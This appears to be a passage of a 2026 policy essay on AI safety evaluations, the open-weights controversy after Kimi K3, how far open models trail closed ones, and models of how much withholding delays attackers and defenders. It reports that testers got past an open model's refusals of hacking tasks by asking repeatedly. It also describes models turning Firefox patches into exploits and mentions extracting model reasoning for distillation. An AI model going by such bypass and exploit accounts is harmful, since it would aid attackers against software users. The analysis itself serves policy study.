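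METR's reviews of Anthropic give the best evidence so far of what inspection can achieve. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI's role in AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but METR said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. METR was able to publish these disagreements even though Anthropic had given it access.

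But readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. METR's work began before the September promise and is separate from it.

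The redactions again had both a safety reason and a commercial one, but METR was in a much better position than the judges in *Reynolds*, because it had read the evidence and could tell the public whether its conclusions depended on what Anthropic removed. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone.

Most of these inspections check whether a company is understating the danger of its models, whereas Marcus accuses Anthropic of exaggerating it. Evaluators could also test for exaggeration by comparing a withheld model with those already on sale and publishing the difference. The closest current example is the non-profit SecureBio's review of what Anthropic says about biological and chemical weapons, but Reuters reports that SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

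None of the evaluators can order a company to change a restriction, the way the FCC ordered AT&T to drop its ban. Unlike a court, they also depend on the companies for access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of the company's AI systems. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents that evaluators would see only with its consent.

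## The 2026 dispute over open weights: what a delay buys

A developer that withholds its own model cannot stop a rival from publishing one that is nearly as good. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights by the end of the month. K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington. Fearing restrictions, American technology companies published a letter defending open weights, but Anthropic did not sign it.

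### The letter of 24 July

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes options that officials had discussed, including procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings, which would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, so that Americans would need a licence to use their technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies that had stolen American work through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

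Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August.

Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argued that open models let universities and small companies use advanced AI without paying for the most expensive models, and that customers who hold the weights don't depend on one supplier. On safety, they conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they said attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They added that closed models can also fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates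 "single points of failure". They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three biggest companies that did not sign at first, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, led in closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. Fortune (2026) noted that the signatories faced a political difficulty because China's leader, Xi Jinping, had just made a similar appeal for openness.

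### Amodei's reply

On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic posted a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would do nothing about the two dangers that worried him.

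His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train its best model in secret, so a rule about open weights would not affect it. He also feared that people would use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights might be riskier here than closed models, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But a ban would reach only legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers.

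Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The chip controls would restrict a scarce input, as uranium controls do. He thought distillation let Chinese developers get within a few months of the best American models despite having fewer chips.

The two documents agree on more than the publicity suggested. Both accept that nobody can recall published weights, and both support targeted legal measures against unlawful distillation. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it was at least as likely to help attackers more, and he wanted tests before release to settle the question.

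The effect of those tests on open models depends on the pass mark, which Amodei did not specify. A hosted model that is very good at breaking into computers might pass because its developer filters requests and bans abusers. The developer of an open model with the same ability cannot rely on filters, because users can remove them. If regulators tested open models with their safeguards removed, the requirement could amount to a ban on the most capable ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous for this reason. David Sacks again accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

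The signatories' approach has a different weakness, because a government that waits for demonstrated harm can restrict later models but cannot withdraw the one that caused the harm.

### What Washington did

The US government had not banned Chinese models by late November. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had also not put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Anthropic tried to make distillation harder by technical means, such as stopping users from editing a conversation's record to extract a model's reasoning. In November, officials were considering a milder measure that would make companies disclose which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times.

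Amodei got more of what he wanted on chips. The November rule on rented computing power sets its threshold at roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. This may slow the training of future Chinese models but does not affect weights that are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

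In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that American companies already use Chinese models widely because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on abilities extracted from American models. If so, restricting a model's release may lengthen its developer's lead, because rivals need to query a model to distil it.

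The committees' chairmen compared Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American telephone companies kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, because it was cheap and it worked, and replacing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Dependence grows in a similar way in both cases, since each buyer saves money and none has to consider the effect on the country. The comparison is weaker on control, because a company can run a downloaded model on American servers, as Airbnb says it does with the Chinese models it uses, and the developer then cannot turn it off. The committees also warned that a model could still behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss. But a company can usually replace a model by changing its software, whereas a telephone company has to send crews to its masts to replace equipment.

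The Chinese government could also end the supply of open models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not settled how to balance openness against control. In the July speech that seemed to endorse open release, Xi also called for security and "controllability". Webster thinks the risk of cyberattacks on China could persuade officials to stop some releases. How long an American developer's head start lasts therefore depends partly on what the Chinese government decides.

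### The comparison with Linux

The signatories wrote that open-source software had shown that transparency is more secure than obscurity, and that AI might follow the same path. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made a version of this argument in July 2024, when he predicted that open models would overtake closed ones as the free operating system Linux had overtaken companies' own versions of Unix. But in April 2026 Meta released a leading model, Muse Spark, without its weights. Epoch AI lists it as available only through the company's servers.

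When someone finds a flaw in Linux, the maintainers can write one patch, and distributors send it to millions of machines. Users have reason to install it because the flaw puts their own machines at risk. An open model can improve in the same way if the flaw harms its users. For example, if a model writes insecure code, its users will want the corrected version.

The comparison fails when the danger is that someone will use the model against other people. An attacker who has the dangerous copy has no reason to replace it with a safer one, so publishing a better version does not remove the danger, even if every honest user installs it.

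Inspection also helps less than it does with open-source software, because nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that some safety research requires the weights, but it also reports that the safeguards on recent open models achieved little. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

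Open models can even make open-source software less safe for a time. Firefox's developers publish their repairs in the browser's public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla's central patch still works, but attackers can now make better use of the days before it reaches users. Mozilla can respond by shipping updates sooner.

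### How far open models trail

The head start from withholding a model lasts at most until attackers can download an equivalent. Several groups have estimated how long that takes by finding which earlier closed model a new open one matches. Epoch AI combines many tests of general ability into one index, while AISI measures hacking skills. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, assessed both general ability and hacking skills in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June.

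| Source and date | Ability | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

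AISI's two figures suggest that the gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI used a different method for its October figure, so that figure does not show that the gap widened again. The figures for general ability are also rough. In May, Epoch AI put the gap at 8 points on its index, but the plausible ranges overlapped, with 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, the best open model then, and 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

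An open model that is only a few months behind closed models can also be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But closed models had improved quickly in those months, and Claude Fable 5, the best one when yaroslavvb collected the data in June, scored 60. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open developers can match the unusually large gains in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April.

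Kimi K3 illustrates the difference. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. On average, the most capable models exploited 20 of the flaws well enough to let an attacker run any code, while K3 did so with none. On the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

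But K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An attacker who can try many weakly defended companies may not mind failing nine times out of ten. That attacker would have waited only about three months, while one who needed reliable exploits for a modern browser was still waiting. The length of the delay therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as on the models.

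### Who waits, and for how long

The lag between releases doesn't show who has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when withholding slows defenders more than attackers.

In Commey's model, a laboratory with a dangerous AI model can choose between four policies: keep the weights and control access, let selected defenders use the model for a while before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately without safeguards. The choice affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can steal the weights, distil a hosted model or find a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. The third group is the many organisations and volunteers who defend software.

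While the laboratory withholds the weights, defenders and sophisticated attackers each look for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate of *λ* per year, so its chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*) and its average wait is 1/*λ* years. For illustration, he sets *λ* at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, which gives an average wait of just over a year, and at 0.70 for defenders, which gives about 17 months.

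With these rates, sophisticated attackers have a 61 per cent chance of holding a substitute after one year, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. Publishing the weights would have given both groups certain access, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. If both groups can use the model equally well, publication therefore adds more for the group that is slower to find a substitute. When defenders are slower, withholding the weights leaves sophisticated attackers more likely than defenders to have one.

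The result doesn't show that a laboratory should publish. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitute for the model, so publication gives them nearly all of its capability. Sophisticated attackers may also gain more from the model than defenders do, and the release is permanent. Commey accounts for these costs and the benefits of wider access, and finds that each policy is best under some assumptions. Safeguards that experts can remove can still be worth having if they deter enough casual misuse without hindering defenders too much.

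With the illustrative values, early access for selected defenders did slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and publication without safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations he tried, not the odds that a policy is right. The share for controlled access rose from 7.7 to 32.3 per cent when he widened the range of assumptions.

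Nobody has measured how quickly attackers or defenders find substitutes, and Commey does not claim to have estimated it. His model also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but in 2026 the most likely substitute was a rival's open model, which both groups could download on the same day. They still might not be able to use it equally soon, because Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI chips, which a government can afford more easily than a small hospital can.

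The model is more useful for judging a head start, which protects a defender only if they install a defence before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Suppose that, on average, a defender needs two years and attackers find a substitute in three months, and that the developer waits a year. Commey's formula gives the defender an 11 per cent chance of finishing in time. Waiting indefinitely would barely raise that, because attackers will usually have found a substitute long before the defender is ready.

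### Five months, at different speeds of repair

A simpler calculation shows how much the benefit of a delay depends on the speed of repair. If defenders close half of the remaining holes every *h* months, the share still open after a delay of *D* months is 2^(−*D*/*h*).

A delay of five months is within the range AISI measured. If defenders close half the remaining holes every two months, about 18 per cent will still be open after five months. If they need 24 months to close half, about 87 per cent will still be open.

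| Time to close half the holes | Still open after 4 months | After 5 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 18% | 9% |
| 6 months | 63% | 56% | 45% |
| 24 months | 89% | 87% | 82% |

For slow defenders, a lag of seven months is hardly better than one of four. The fastest defenders in the table need less than seven months to get down to 10 per cent, and the slowest need more than six and a half years. In the formula, halving the repair time has the same effect as doubling the delay. Paying people to repair open-source software could therefore improve security as much as several more months of withholding, without keeping the model from anyone.

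The formula leaves out several things that make a delay less valuable. The next table starts with 1,000 holes, a repair time of two months and a delay of five months, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Holes still open when attackers get the model |
|---|---|
| None | 177 |
| Programmers create 20 new flaws a month | 224 |
| A third of the holes are in systems whose owners lack access to the model and repair nothing | 451 |
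| Attackers steal the weights after one month | 707 |

An early theft does the most damage here, so a developer that relies on a head start also has to guard the weights well. The calculation also counts every flaw equally, though an attacker may need only one of the 177. Defenders will probably fix the easy flaws first and then slow down. Attackers may also learn from each patch how to exploit machines without it.

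Project Glasswing suggests that repair times vary widely. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws within weeks, but by November open-source maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. That percentage does not give a value for *h*, because Anthropic kept sending new reports.

### Patches and vaccines

Amodei used biology to explain why he doubted that wide access would favour defenders. He worried that a sufficiently capable model might let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could start a pandemic. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

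This case has a large *h* in the calculation. People have no immunity to a new virus, and nobody can correct that with a software update. Someone must develop a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. The 24-month figure is only an illustration, but if it were right, a five-month delay would leave most people as exposed as before.

This explains why Amodei expects open release to be more dangerous in biology, but it also means a short head start would achieve little there. Withholding a model would still keep it from attackers for a while, but defenders would need years to prepare, and one company cannot keep the ability from attackers that long while open models follow within months. Amodei accepted that safety tests would have to be global to work. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too.

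One objection to Amodei's argument is that he assumes attackers could use the model's help. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, beginners with AI did no better on the main tasks than beginners without it. *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that terrorists have been very bad at biology. The median number of deaths in the incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups is zero. Familiar agents such as anthrax also don't spread from person to person, so an attack is hard to scale up. Defenders have options besides vaccines, such as controlling the materials and equipment an attacker needs, and Amodei's argument requires those controls to fail as well.

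The Astral Codex Ten essay also expects a warning before any catastrophe. It argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that governments will react strongly to the first small attack that relied on AI. It says that campaigning for restrictions before then would use up political support and fail. The essay takes seriously the objection that such attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that AI might pass from the mild stage to the catastrophic one before anyone attempts an attack. It replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would alarm governments first.

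That strategy can work if models become dangerous in small steps. A ban after the first attack could not recall weights already released, but those models would be only slightly dangerous, and the ban could stop the next ones. But if one open release brought a large jump in ability, the first warning might come from a model nobody could withdraw. AISI saw jumps of that size in hacking ability in April 2026, in two closed models whose developers could still restrict them. Nobody knows whether progress in biology will be as sudden.

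Some software is also slow to repair. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's claim suits a browser that updates itself overnight, but a hospital's medical devices can run for years without updates. For those devices, *h* may be closer to the vaccine figure than to the browser figure.
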